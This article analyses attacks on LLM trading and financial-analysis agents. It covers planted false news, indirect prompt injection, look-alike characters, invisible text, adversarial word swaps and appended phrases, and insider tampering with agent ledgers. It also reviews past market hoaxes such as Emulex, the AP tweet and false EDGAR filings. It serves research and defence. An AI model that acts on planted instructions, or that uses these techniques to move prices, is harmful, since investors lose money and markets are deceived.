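# Manipulating LLM trading and financial-analysis agents with planted news and filings

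## How language-model agents turn news and filings into trades

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read market data and text and decide whether to buy, sell or hold a security. The text comes from news wires, social media and listed companies' filings, such as quarterly results and annual reports. False news moved markets before these agents existed. In 2013, a hoax tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account briefly sank US share prices. But an LLM agent can act on almost any text with no person in between, and brokers such as Robinhood have begun to give these agents access to customers' accounts. This makes planted text a concern. Planted text is any text that an attacker publishes or alters so that a financial agent will read it.

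### Positions and borrowed money

A trader who owns a stock has a long position and gains when the price rises. To take a short position, a trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. HOLD means the agent places no new order and keeps its current position, if any. The effect of SELL depends on whether the program can take short positions. If it can, SELL may open one. In a long-only program, SELL can only close an existing position, and it has no effect if there is none.

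Buying power is the most an account can invest, which is the owner's money plus what the broker will lend. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives its test agent $10,000 of each. If that agent invests everything and the price falls by 10%, the owner loses $2,000, or 20% of their own money. Drawdown is the fall from an account's highest value. An account that climbs from $10,000 to $12,000 and then drops to $9,000 has lost 10% overall, but its maximum drawdown is 25%.

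### One headline, four systems

A real headline from 2024 read "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion". How it can affect a portfolio depends on the steps an agent takes between reading it and placing an order.

In the trading system that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built for their experiments, the language model scores text and decides nothing. An LLM first matches the headline to a company in the portfolio. This is harder than it looks, because the news vendor Refinitiv returns the Nvidia headline for a search on Microsoft too: the article mentions Microsoft, whose shares fell. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, then gives the headline a sentiment score between −1 (bad news) and 1 (good news). The program averages the day's scores for each company, and then averages the last seven daily figures.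 Meanwhile a separate neural network forecasts tomorrow's price from the past 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The program combines the two signals:

S = a × F + b × N, with a + b = 1

Here F is the forecast price change as a fraction of today's price, N is the seven-day sentiment, and a and b are weights that the researchers tuned on earlier data. If S is above a set threshold, the program goes long. If S is below the negative of that threshold, it goes short. Otherwise it holds cash. The order goes through when the market next opens.

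A single headline has little effect on the seven-day average. On a day with nine headlines about Nvidia, changing one score by a full point moves the average by 1/63, or about 0.016, though the effect lasts a week. An attacker can move the average more by tampering with all of a company's headlines on the chosen day, as the attacker in Rizvani and colleagues' model does.

An agent that decides in a single model call has no such averaging. The test agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* is 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each request contains the price, a set of technical indicators (figures that traders compute from past prices to judge a trend), the current position, the buying power, the news text and standing instructions to follow the trend. The model replies with an action, a number of shares and two prices at which to close the position, one to take a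 profit and one to cap a loss. The request includes the full Nvidia headline, and only the rest of the request can offset its influence. Wang and Saxena defend this simple design on grounds of speed and cost. They argue that the advantage from a piece of news fades within seconds or minutes, while systems that make many model calls spend minutes on each decision. Their argument suggests that a private investor could sensibly run such an agent, but it is weaker evidence than a count of what investors actually run.

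*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead models a whole trading firm, with a separate LLM agent for each job. Four analysts work in parallel. One reads financial statements and earnings reports, which is how company filings enter the system. Another searches Reddit and X for investor sentiment, a third reads the news, and a fourth studies price patterns. The news analyst includes the Nvidia headline in a written report. Two researchers, one arguing for the stock and one against, debate the four reports for a set number of rounds, and a facilitator records the prevailing view. A trader agent then drafts a decision with its reasons, three risk reviewers (one bold, one neutral, one cautious) debate it, and a fund manager agent approves the result.

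By then the headline is at most a sentence inside a summary of an argument. The handovers may or may not have weakened it. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang et al., 2026), which attacks a team of this kind, notes that a later agent can amplify a corrupted report by trusting and restating it. A majority vote among analysts can discard the report, but only if the honest analysts agree.

A research assistant analyzes information for people but does not trade. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes FinRobot as a financial-analysis system that assists human traders, and Xiao and colleagues also distinguish assistants that supply analysis from agents that trade. An assistant turns the Nvidia headline into a line in a research note or a reason for a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. That person is an uncertain safeguard, because someone who reads only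 the note sees the model's summary of a source and may never look at the source.

Whether an agent recommends a trade or executes it can depend on a single setting. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent, used by one operator, that gives each rule its own level of authority. A rule can only notify the owner, queue an order for approval, or execute a trade automatically within fixed risk limits. The same signal could therefore produce a message on one account and a completed trade on another.

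### Replaying the past

Researchers usually judge these systems by backtest, a replay of a trading strategy on historical prices. In a 14-month backtest by Rizvani and colleagues, a trading program earned a cumulative return (total gain as a share of starting capital) of 7.9% using price forecasts alone and 19.22% with headlines added. If such gains hold up in live trading, they explain why a firm would let a program read the news.

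Test results for these agents may not hold up because of look-ahead bias, which arises when a model has information about what happened after the trading day being tested. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes. Text from after the trading day can slip into the model's input, or the model's training data may cover the test period, in which case the model may have memorized the outcome however carefully the researchers date the input. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of LLM trading. The memory question applied to 16 of them, and 11 of those disclosed nothing relevant to it. Na and colleagues avoid the memory problem by using market data from the first quarter of 2026, after their models' training data ends.

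If a model has memorized prices from the test period, an attack's measured effect could be too small or too large. The model may keep its original decision despite a false report, which makes the agent look more robust than it is. Memorization can also inflate the return in the run without the attack, which leaves more to lose and makes the damage look larger.

### What attackers do, and what they can reach

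To make altered text, an attacker takes a real headline or post and swaps words, replaces letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, or adds words that a program reads but a person cannot see. Look-alike letters in a company's name can stop the sentiment scorer from matching the headline to the stock, and invisible words can make it score good news as bad. Invented news reports a false event in ordinary language and contains no command to the model. A hidden instruction tells the model what to do. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside material that the model was only supposed to read.

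Papers define these categories differently. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, classifies look-alike characters as prompt injection, so two papers that report on "prompt injection" may have tested quite different things.

An attacker's access matters as much as their technique. The weakest attacker can only publish, for example through an account on X or Reddit or on a website that the agent's news search picks up. An attacker who controls a publisher or a feed, such as a rogue editor or an intruder at a news vendor, can change text that the agent's owner has some reason to trust. So can a listed company, which writes its own filings. Rizvani and colleagues repeat an earlier conjecture that a dishonest firm might mask bad news in a filing so that analysts' search software misses it.

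Inside access means being able to change an agent's prompts, tools, memory or records. *TradeTrap* (2025) splits a trading agent into four parts and looks for weak points in each. The parts gather information, form a strategy, keep the ledger of positions and execute trades. Falsifying the ledger, for example, could mislead the agent about what it owns. An outsider with a social media account cannot do that, so an insider's high success rate is weak evidence of how often an outsider would succeed. For this reason, Na and colleagues, who test both kinds of attacker, warn against reading their results as a ranking.

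An attacker who can only publish may use hidden instructions or invented news, among other attacks. A hidden instruction succeeds only if the model departs from its task, while invented news can work on a model that follows its task correctly. An agent told to treat news as evidence is doing its job when it sells on a false report that the chief executive has been arrested. Wang and Saxena (2026) conclude in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of 15 published designs, that filters built to catch injected commands miss plausible false news.

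*Fake News, Real Crashes*, by the same two researchers, argues that a false report and a true report of the same event can match in wording, tone and structure. To the extent that they do, it argues, a filter that examines only the text cannot block more of the false reports without also blocking more of the true ones. The argument is sound but applies less widely than it may seem to, because some fakes are clumsy and a system can also check whether other outlets carry the story or whether the company has filed anything about it. Only experiments can show which kind of attack changes more decisions, since the difference in mechanism does not settle that question.

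### Two ways to count a success

Every attack experiment compares the agent's decision under attack with its clean decision, which it makes on the same day without the attack. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack works, but researchers disagree about what counts as working.

Na and colleagues use a targeted rate. They choose a target decision, such as SELL, and exclude days on which the agent chooses SELL without the attack. The rate is the share of the remaining days on which the attack changes the decision to SELL. In their experiments with invented news, Wang and Saxena use an any-change rate, the share of all trials in which the decision differs from the one made without the attack, including changes in the number of shares.

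Suppose that without an attack, an agent's decisions over 10 days are 4 BUY, 3 HOLD and 3 SELL, and the attacker wants SELL. The attack changes 2 of the 7 non-SELL days to SELL and 2 BUY days to HOLD.

| Effect of the attack | Days | Targeted rate | Any-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUY or HOLD becomes SELL | 2 | success | success |
| BUY becomes HOLD | 2 | failure | success |
| BUY or HOLD stays the same | 3 | failure | failure |
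| SELL stays SELL | 3 | left out | failure |
| **Result** | **10** | **2/7 = 29%** | **4/10 = 40%** |

The same attack on the same agent scores 29% by the targeted rate and 40% by the any-change rate, and both figures are correct. The targeted rate ignores the two cancelled purchases, although an attacker who hopes for a lower price might welcome them. The any-change rate would count even a SELL that turned into a BUY as a success. It also depends on the agent giving steady answers, since a model whose answers vary between runs would produce "successes" without any attack. Wang and Saxena checked for this by repeating 150 decisions without planted text and found no changes. The targeted rate also has a weakness, because its denominator changes with the action the attacker wants. Of the 305 combinations of asset and day that Na and colleagues tested, an attack could aim for SELL on 225 but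 for BUY on only 183.

### From a changed decision to money

Both rates measure only whether planted text changes the agent's decision. They don't measure whether the text reaches the agent, whether the changed decision causes a trade, or whether anyone makes or loses money on that trade.

Researchers often assume the first step in their experiments. Wang and Saxena add their invented item directly to the agent's input, and Na and colleagues replace or alter a tenth of the items the agent reads, so neither test shows that a stranger's post would get through a working news feed. The third step is not guaranteed either. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven published designs, including TradingAgents, and found that none had a path for turning a decision into a broker order. A user would have to build that path and might add an approval step or a limit.

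Xu and colleagues list the integrity of a decision and economic loss as separate outcomes, and an attack can compromise a decision without causing a loss. For example, a false report that leads an agent to sell a stock just before a real fall saves the agent's owner money. The attacker profits from the agent's mistake only if they took a position in advance, such as a short sale before false bad news, and the price moves far enough to cover the cost of trading.

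## Market hoaxes before language-model agents

Regulators and courts have published detailed accounts of the trades behind past market hoaxes. These accounts, mostly from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), show how people have profited from false news.

### A false press release: Emulex, 2000

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student, was losing money on a short sale. According to the SEC (2000), he had shorted 3,000 shares of Emulex, a California technology company, at an average price of $80, and a rise above $113 had left him more than $97,000 behind. Jakob had until recently worked at Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. Using an alias and posing as a representative of Emulex, he emailed Internet Wire a false release announcing that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company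 would restate a profit as a loss.

Internet Wire published the false Emulex release at 9:30 a.m. on August 25. The stock crashed only after a news service put the claims in a headline at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell 59%, from $103.94 to $43, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29 after learning from Emulex that the release was false. After trading resumed, the stock closed at $105.75, slightly above its price before the headline.

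Investors who had sold during the fall did not benefit from the recovery, but Jakob profited from both. He closed his short position just before the halt, for a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold after three days for a further profit of $186,000.

Investigators traced the release within a few hours, as the broadcaster News On 6 reported, and the SEC sued Jakob within a week. He pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, and a court in the civil case ordered him to repay about $353,000 and pay a $102,642 penalty.

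### False headlines: the AP tweet, Litecoin and the tariff pause

The Associated Press (AP) hoax moved a whole market and ended much sooner. On April 23, 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group, took over the news agency's Twitter account. At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, the group posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) follows the reaction second by second on the Toronto Stock Exchange, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. An AP reporter posted the first clear denial at 1:10:02, and the fund recovered about as quickly as it had fallen.

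Accounts of the hoax usually put its cost at about $136 billion. The California broadcaster KQED noted that this is a Reuters estimate of the value the S&P 500 briefly lost. The loss was on paper, since only people who traded in those few minutes gained or lost anything. In Toronto, 489 securities fell, but 219 rose and 1,405 did not move. Mining stocks tended to rise, while banking and finance stocks tended to fall.

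The research does not measure how much trading algorithms contributed to the crash, though many people have blamed them. Baldauf and Mollner studied liquidity providers, traders who post standing offers to buy and sell. The faster ones withdrew their outdated offers sooner and were first to post new ones. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster brokerage earned 79 cents a second more from such trades than a slower one. These findings show which traders coped better with the fall, but don't establish its cause. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, a study of commentary on the event, concedes that the speed of the crash and the secrecy around trading algorithms make causal claims difficult.

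There is no sign that the hackers traded on their tweet. In *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against two men, including perpetrating a hoax about a terrorist attack. It alleged that some members of the group extorted money from hacked businesses but mentioned no profit from the fall in share prices. The Washington Times (2018) reported that both men were still at large and that a third member had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016.

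On September 13, 2021, someone planted a false press release on the distribution service GlobeNewswire, announcing that Walmart's online stores would accept Litecoin, a minor cryptocurrency. Reuters, CNBC and Bloomberg covered the claim, according to Bloomberg News' *Walmart, GlobeNewswire probe fake statement on crypto deal* (2021), and Litecoin rose by as much as 33%. Crawley (2021), on the news site CoinDesk, recorded a rise from $175.45 to $225.75 and a fall back to $178. Bitcoin, a far larger cryptocurrency, rose by only 1.8%. The episode lasted about an hour.

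The Litecoin Foundation shared the false release on Twitter, where anyone checking the story would have found it confirmed until the foundation deleted its post. Walmart (2021) then denied any relationship with Litecoin. GlobeNewswire blamed a fraudulent user account and tightened its login checks, according to its statement in GOBankingRates' *Phony Litecoin-Walmart Partnership Announcement Has Fraud To Blame as Prices Tumble*. Neither company named a culprit or said who had profited.

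In April 2025, a false tariff headline moved US stocks without a forged document or a stolen account. It began when a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide. At 10:11 a.m. a post on X claimed that a pause was coming, and stocks surged within minutes. CNBC put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. Stocks fell back once the White House denied the report.

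This sequence comes from Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power...* (2026), which relays an analysis by CNN. Despite its title, the article treats the tariff headline as a case that did not involve AI. The evidence is thinner than for the other hoaxes, because Market Realist doesn't say how large the rise was and does not establish that the first person to post the claim meant to deceive anyone. But the case shows a weakness in checking a story by counting the outlets that report it, since Reuters looked like a second source when it was only repeating the first.

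### False filings on the regulator's own website

EDGAR is the SEC's public database of company filings. Filers need access codes, and the application for them must be notarized. Notarization concerns the filer's identity, not the accuracy of what is filed. After the Avon hoax of 2015, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the SEC to ask how it verified filings. According to Grassley (2015), the agency first responded that EDGAR was simply a repository and that investors should not rely on its contents as accurate. He put the volume at about 4,000 filings a day. A false document on EDGAR gains credibility from appearing on an official site, even though the SEC does not vouch for it.

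A filing about Avon, the cosmetics company, appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, at 11:34 a.m. on May 14, 2015. In it, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners claimed to have offered $18.75 a share for Avon, whose shares were trading at $6.60. According to Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015), the sender issued no press release and used no other channel. InvestorPlace's timeline shows that the price had risen more than 5% by 11:36, which triggered an automatic trading halt. Bloomberg did not report the offer until 11:43, so the first buyers, whether people or programs, were probably reacting to the EDGAR filing itself.

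At its peak the stock was up about 20%. By 11:56 Business Insider was reporting that the bidder might not exist, and five minutes later the stock had lost most of that gain. Trading volume for the day was more than five times the average. The document was a poor forgery, in which the Los Angeles Times (2015) found numerous typos, including a misspelling of the bidder's name.

The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Bulgaria and accused a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev. His account held Avon contracts for difference, which pay out according to how far a share price moves, without the holder owning the share. The contracts had been losing value for months. He allegedly sold almost half of them during the spike and made about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have. The SEC also compared trading across several suspicious events and linked Nedev and his associates to a false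 EDGAR filing about Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012 and a false press release about the insurer Tower Group in 2014.

The bidder in the Avon filing, PTG, turned out to be fictitious. Three weeks after the filing, a court froze two accounts holding about $2 million. The SEC reported that prosecutors later indicted Nedev. The civil case ended in 2020, when the court ordered him to pay a $470,000 penalty. According to the SEC (2020), two companies that owned the accounts agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and about $31,000 in repaid profits and interest.

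A trader in Pakistan, Nauman Aly, made far more from a similar price move because he used call options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. It can cost very little when the share trades below that price, and its value can multiply if the share rises. On April 12, 2016, Aly spent $18,500 on options in Integrated Device Technology, a chip maker. Eighteen minutes later, according to the SEC, he filed a false statement on EDGAR that he and six other investors had acquired 5.1% of the company and were offering to buy the rest. The stock jumped more than 25% within minutes, and Aly made $425,000, about 23 times what he had spent. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2018) noted that he had no formal training in business or investment.

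Robert Murray, a 24-year-old mechanical engineer, read about the Avon and Aly cases before trying the same thing with Fitbit, which made wearable fitness devices. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2017), he used a forged notary stamp to obtain EDGAR access for a sham company. He then spent $887 on call options and filed a false offer of $12.50 a share. The filing became public at 10:59 a.m. on November 10, 2016. By 11:10 the price had risen from $8.41 to $9.28, and Murray sold all his options in the next three minutes for a profit of $3,118. A partner, Mark Burns, made about $13,000, according to the SEC (2018). Fitbit denied the offer later that day. Murray pleaded guilty and received two years in prison, according to a further SEC release (2018).

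Investors do not seem to have fully believed any of these offers. If they had, the share price would have risen close to the price on offer. In three of the cases it covered only a small part of the distance:

| Target of the false offer | Offer above market price | Largest rise | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, 2012 | 27% | 4.6% | 17% |
| Avon, 2015 | 181% | 20% | 11% |
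| Fitbit, 2016 | 49% | 10% | 21% |

The SEC calculated that Murray would have made about $53,200 if Fitbit had reached $12.50. Even a genuine bid usually leaves some gap between the share price and the offer, because a deal can fail, but these gaps were very wide. A hoax can evidently make money even when most of the market doubts it, because it needs only enough buyers to lift the price for the few minutes in which the attacker sells.

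### How typical these cases are

All of these hoaxes came to light, and most led to charges. Unnoticed schemes leave no such record, so the prosecuted cases may overstate both the size of a typical price move and the chance of getting caught. They also leave out most pump-and-dump schemes, a more common type of fraud in which a promoter buys a cheap stock, praises it in posts, newsletters or paid articles, and sells to the people who believe the praise. The claims are often exaggerations or selective facts, which are harder for a company to refute than a takeover offer it never received.

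Event studies are better suited to measuring an average effect. A researcher collects many false articles or promotions and calculates each stock's abnormal return, the price change beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. Wang and Saxena describe the evidence that social-media manipulation produces abnormal returns as well established, but they cite the studies without giving samples or effect sizes. Their account supports the claim that manipulation can move prices, but it does not establish how far an ordinary promotional post moves a stock or which companies are most exposed.

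Researchers often expect smaller companies to be more vulnerable, because a given amount of buying moves a thinly traded stock further. The hoaxes only partly fit this expectation. Litecoin moved far more than Bitcoin, but the false release was about Litecoin. Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory's stock moved less than that of Avon, a much larger company, but the sham offer for Rocky Mountain was also far less generous. Thin trading also limits the attacker, because a price that a few orders can raise may fall when the attacker tries to sell.

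### Whether the law reaches text that only a machine reads

The main US rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. As set out in the SEC's complaint against Murray, the rule prohibits three things in connection with buying or selling securities: using a device or scheme to defraud, making an untrue statement of a material fact or misleading by leaving one out, and engaging in a practice that operates as a fraud or deceit "upon any person". A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC must also show scienter, meaning that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

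The court found Aly liable for both false statements and a fraudulent scheme. According to the SEC (2018), the judge held that Aly made the statements by signing the filings, that they were false and material, and that he acted with scienter. Invented news aimed at LLM trading agents involves the same kind of false statement. For example, a false report that a chief executive has resigned is an untrue statement of a material fact, whether a person or a program reads it first.

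It is less clear how the rule applies to text that people cannot see. A false statement in invisible type could still be material, because a reasonable investor would care about its content if they could read it. But a hidden instruction to sell states no fact, and neither do stray invisible words that make a program score good news as bad. For either of these, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the prohibitions on schemes and deceptive practices, and argue that the attacker deceived the agent's owner through the program. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but none of the cases above tested it, because they all involved false claims in plain language.

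Rule 10b-5 is also limited to securities, so it covers a hoax like the Litecoin release only if the cryptocurrency counts as one. Prosecutors can use other laws, as they did when they charged Jakob with wire fraud and brought hacking charges over the AP tweet.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight than the US rule on the effect on the market. Under Article 12, manipulation includes spreading information, by any means, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. The person responsible must have known, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading, but need not have traded. Because this test depends on signals rather than on who reads the text, it seems to suit machine-only text better than the US reasonable-investor test. A bare command to a model is still hard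 to classify as false information, though it might fall under the article's provision on other behavior that affects a price through deception. Neither the US rule nor the European one clearly settles whether machine-only text counts as manipulation.

### What changes when the reader is an agent

Most of the hoaxers needed a channel that other people trusted. Jakob's release was public for 43 minutes before a news service picked it up and the price collapsed. Journalists had a chance to stop the hoax, though they failed to. Wang and Saxena argue that LLM trading agents remove the need for a trusted channel, because any text that enters an agent's feed can influence it. An agent that read press releases directly could have sold Emulex at 9:31. But the contrast with the past is less sharp than they suggest, because traders bought Avon on an unverified filing before any news outlet had mentioned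 it, and in 2025 they bought on a post on X.

Agents also change the timing of trades on a hoax, though not always in the attacker's favor. Wang and Saxena point out that a supervised trading desk had three minutes to question the AP tweet, while an agent can trade with no such check. This difference matters only for agents that act immediately. The system built by Rizvani and colleagues waits for the next market open, so it would have acted on the AP story the following morning, after prices had recovered and when the denial was in the same news feed. Selling that late might lose its owner money, but it would not help an attacker who needed the price to fall the day before.

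Hoaxes ended quickly because people could see the false claim and deny it. Emulex contacted Nasdaq, and AP staff posted corrections within minutes. If an attacker hides text inside a genuine headline, the company has nothing to deny and a journalist sees nothing wrong. The human readers who amplified every earlier hoax don't see the text either, so any price movement has to start with the agents' own orders. Whether agents could trade together on a scale that moves a price is a separate question.

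A hoaxer targeting language-model agents still needs to take a position beforehand, and doing so still leaves records. Murray disguised his internet address when he filed the false offer, but he bought the options from his employer's network, in a brokerage account that had never traded Fitbit before. Investigators can look for such trades whether people or language models read the planted text. Such records are less likely to deter someone abroad. Nedev lost his civil case by default, and the two men charged over the AP tweet, who had no known position to trace, were still free five years later.

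## Experiments that alter real headlines and posts

Researchers were testing small changes to genuine headlines and posts before LLM trading agents existed.

### Reposted tweets with one word changed

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, three neural networks that use past prices and tweets about 88 stocks to forecast whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. These networks are far simpler than the models behind today's agents. Because Twitter users can quote other people's tweets but can't edit them, Xie and colleagues copied a genuine tweet, changed one word to a near-synonym, and added the copy to the network's input as a quote tweet alongside the original. In one example, changing a verb in a tweet about the mining company BHP turned Stocknet's forecast from a rise to a fall.

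The attack reversed between 11.8% and 19.7% of forecasts, depending on the network and on how the researchers chose the word. A network may change its forecast after almost any addition to its input. As a baseline, Xie and colleagues made changes at random, which reversed 4.5% of Stocknet's forecasts, 5.1% of FinGRU's and 11.9% of FinLSTM's. Carefully chosen words reversed clearly more forecasts, though for FinLSTM random changes reversed more than half as many. The rates cover only forecasts that were correct before the attack, and an attacker cannot know in advance which forecasts will be correct.

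The researchers also tried replacing the original tweet with the altered copy. This worked much better than adding the copy beside it, but only someone who controls the original text could replace it.

To estimate the losses from the attack, the researchers simulated an account starting with $10,000 that buys the stocks Stocknet expects to rise and sells them a day later. After about two years, the account held 75% of its starting money without the attack and 43% with it. The strategy was already losing money before the attack added $3,200 to its losses, so few investors would have kept using it long enough to lose that much. IBM Research's article about the work, *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, says that academics built the three networks and that traders probably did not use them directly.

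In the same article, Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, says that an attacker needs no access to an investor's model, but the experiment does not show this. Xie and colleagues chose each word using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter a model's output. Computing them requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker could choose words using a public model and hope they also fool a private one, but the reported success rates don't cover that case.

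Swaps like these may also change the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-swap attack methods on BERT, an early language model from Google. Using human judgments of individual swaps, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Xie and colleagues used a different method, but their BHP example has a similar flaw, since the altered sentence is no longer normal English.

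### Added phrases that flip a label

Later attacks used language models to write more natural text. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) had GPT-4o reword financial text so that sentiment models would misclassify it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ChameleonAttack in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. It appends a phrase to the original sentence without changing the sentence itself.

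Finding a phrase that works is hard because language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. ChameleonAttack starts with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary in each position, because a program can adjust the weights gradually, following the gradients toward the wrong answer. It then narrows each blend to a single token. The result is usually gibberish, so a second language model rewrites it as fluent text.

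Liu and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, RoBERTa and two finance models, FinBERT and FinGPT, using tweets, forum posts and news sentences that people had labeled as good or bad news. The success rate they highlight, 93.4%, is the highest of 32 results and comes from FinBERT on positive tweets, but all 32 were above 84%. TextFooler, an older word-swap method, had success rates between 6.1% and 8.7% on FinBERT.

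This success depends on access to the model's internals. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradients with a random search, the success rate on FinBERT fell from 92.5% to 12.3%, and they acknowledge that the need for internal access limits the attack on closed commercial models. But anyone can download FinBERT, so an attacker who correctly guessed that a firm used the standard version could prepare the phrase on an identical copy.

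An attack succeeds in these experiments if it makes a model mislabel a piece of text, whether or not the error would lead to a bad trade. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) uses sentence labeling only as a preliminary check on sentiment models, on the grounds that predicting a stock's movement requires a program to combine many noisy articles. Liu and colleagues also attacked three more complex systems, including the research assistant FinRobot. When FinRobot used Qwen3-8B as its underlying model, the attack cut its accuracy from 89% to 36%. They call this 53-point fall an attack success rate too, although it is not the share of attempts that worked. The tests on these systems measured accuracy and related scores, not orders or returns.

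It is also unclear how well the added phrases preserve meaning. Liu and colleagues report a naturalness score of 4.5 out of 5 and conclude that human evaluators would not notice the attack, but the scores came from a language model. To check meaning, they compared numerical representations of the original and altered text, a method that can rate two sentences as similar even when one describes a rise and the other a fall. If an added phrase contains bad news, a model that labels the whole text as negative has read it correctly, and the attack would be closer to invented news than to a trick that fools only machines.

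### Look-alike characters and invisible text

Rizvani and colleagues measured how misread headlines affect the balance of a simulated trading account. Their program, described earlier, combines a price forecast with the sentiment of recent headlines. It traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Eli Lilly, ExxonMobil, JPMorgan Chase, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The account started with $1 million, and the simulation included trading costs. Without an attack, the program earned 19.22% over the 14 months.

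Each attack run altered the headlines of one stock on one day and left everything else unchanged. The program then traded to the end of the 14 months, and the researchers compared its final return with that of the clean run. They repeated this for every stock on every day it had at least one headline, which took about 8,000 runs across two attacks.

One attack replaces letters in the company's name with look-alike characters. The Latin A and the Cyrillic А, for example, look the same on screen, but a computer stores them as different numbers. If the program then fails to match the headline to its company, it leaves the headline out of that company's sentiment score.

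The other attack uses invisible text. A web page's formatting code can keep a browser from displaying certain words, but a program that reads the underlying code still receives them along with the visible headline. Rizvani and colleagues added the same short phrase about business trouble to every headline they attacked.

They first tried both attacks on nine Nvidia headlines from August 1, 2024. The program matched eight of them to Nvidia without an attack, but none when the company's name contained look-alike characters. Invisible text turned all seven positive headlines negative and made the other two more negative, lowering the average score for the nine from about 0.50 to −0.89.

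### How one day's news cancels a purchase

The effect of an attack depends on how close the program's score, S = a × F + b × N, is to the threshold for buying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.95, b is 0.05 and the program buys when S is above 0.01. The price forecast F is a rise of 0.5%, and the seven-day sentiment N is 0.2, including a score of 0.6 for today. Then:

S = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0148

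The program buys. If invisible text lowers today's sentiment from 0.6 to −0.9, N falls by 1.5/7, or about 0.21, to just below zero. The score drops to 0.0040, and the program keeps its cash. Look-alike characters would have a weaker effect on the same day. If the program counts a day with no matched headlines as zero, the score falls only to 0.0105, and the program still buys.

| Today's headlines | Today's sentiment | Seven-day average | Score | Decision |
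|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.0148 | Buy |
| With look-alike characters | 0 | 0.114 | 0.0105 | Buy |
| With invisible text | −0.9 | −0.014 | 0.0040 | Hold cash |

The altered day stays in the average for another six days, so an attack that fails to change that day's decision may still change a later one.

### What the attacks did to returns

The version of the program that uses FinBERT failed to match 99.1% of the headlines with look-alike characters (5,957 of 6,012) to the right company. The program matched 90.04% of the headlines correctly before they were altered, so the attack accounts for about 89 percentage points of that failure rate. FinBERT only scores sentiment, so these figures presumably reflect the weakness of whatever model did the matching.

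Invisible text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines. This figure probably understates how many headlines the attack affected, since making an already negative headline more negative could not count as a reversal.

Look-alike characters lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and invisible text lowered it by 3.18. On a starting balance of $1 million, those reductions are $36,700 and $31,800. The account still made a profit in the average run. Rizvani and colleagues point out that its owner would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack, since the owner never sees what the program would have earned without it.

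Individual results varied widely around the averages. The worst case for both attacks was altering Tesla's headlines on February 28, 2024, which lowered the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5%. But an attack with look-alike characters on Nvidia's headlines the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. Invisible text lowered the return in 77.3% of runs and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest.

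Hiding a headline from the program cost more on average than reversing its meaning, possibly because look-alike characters also hide bad news, which can lead the program to keep a stock it should have sold. Adding invisible bad news changes little on a day when the real news is already bad.

### How much of the loss comes from the attack

In their abstract, Rizvani and colleagues describe the worst case as a fall of 17.7 percentage points in "annual returns", but the experiment measured cumulative returns over 14 months. On a yearly basis, the clean run earned about 16.3% and the worst run about 1.3%, a difference of 15 percentage points.

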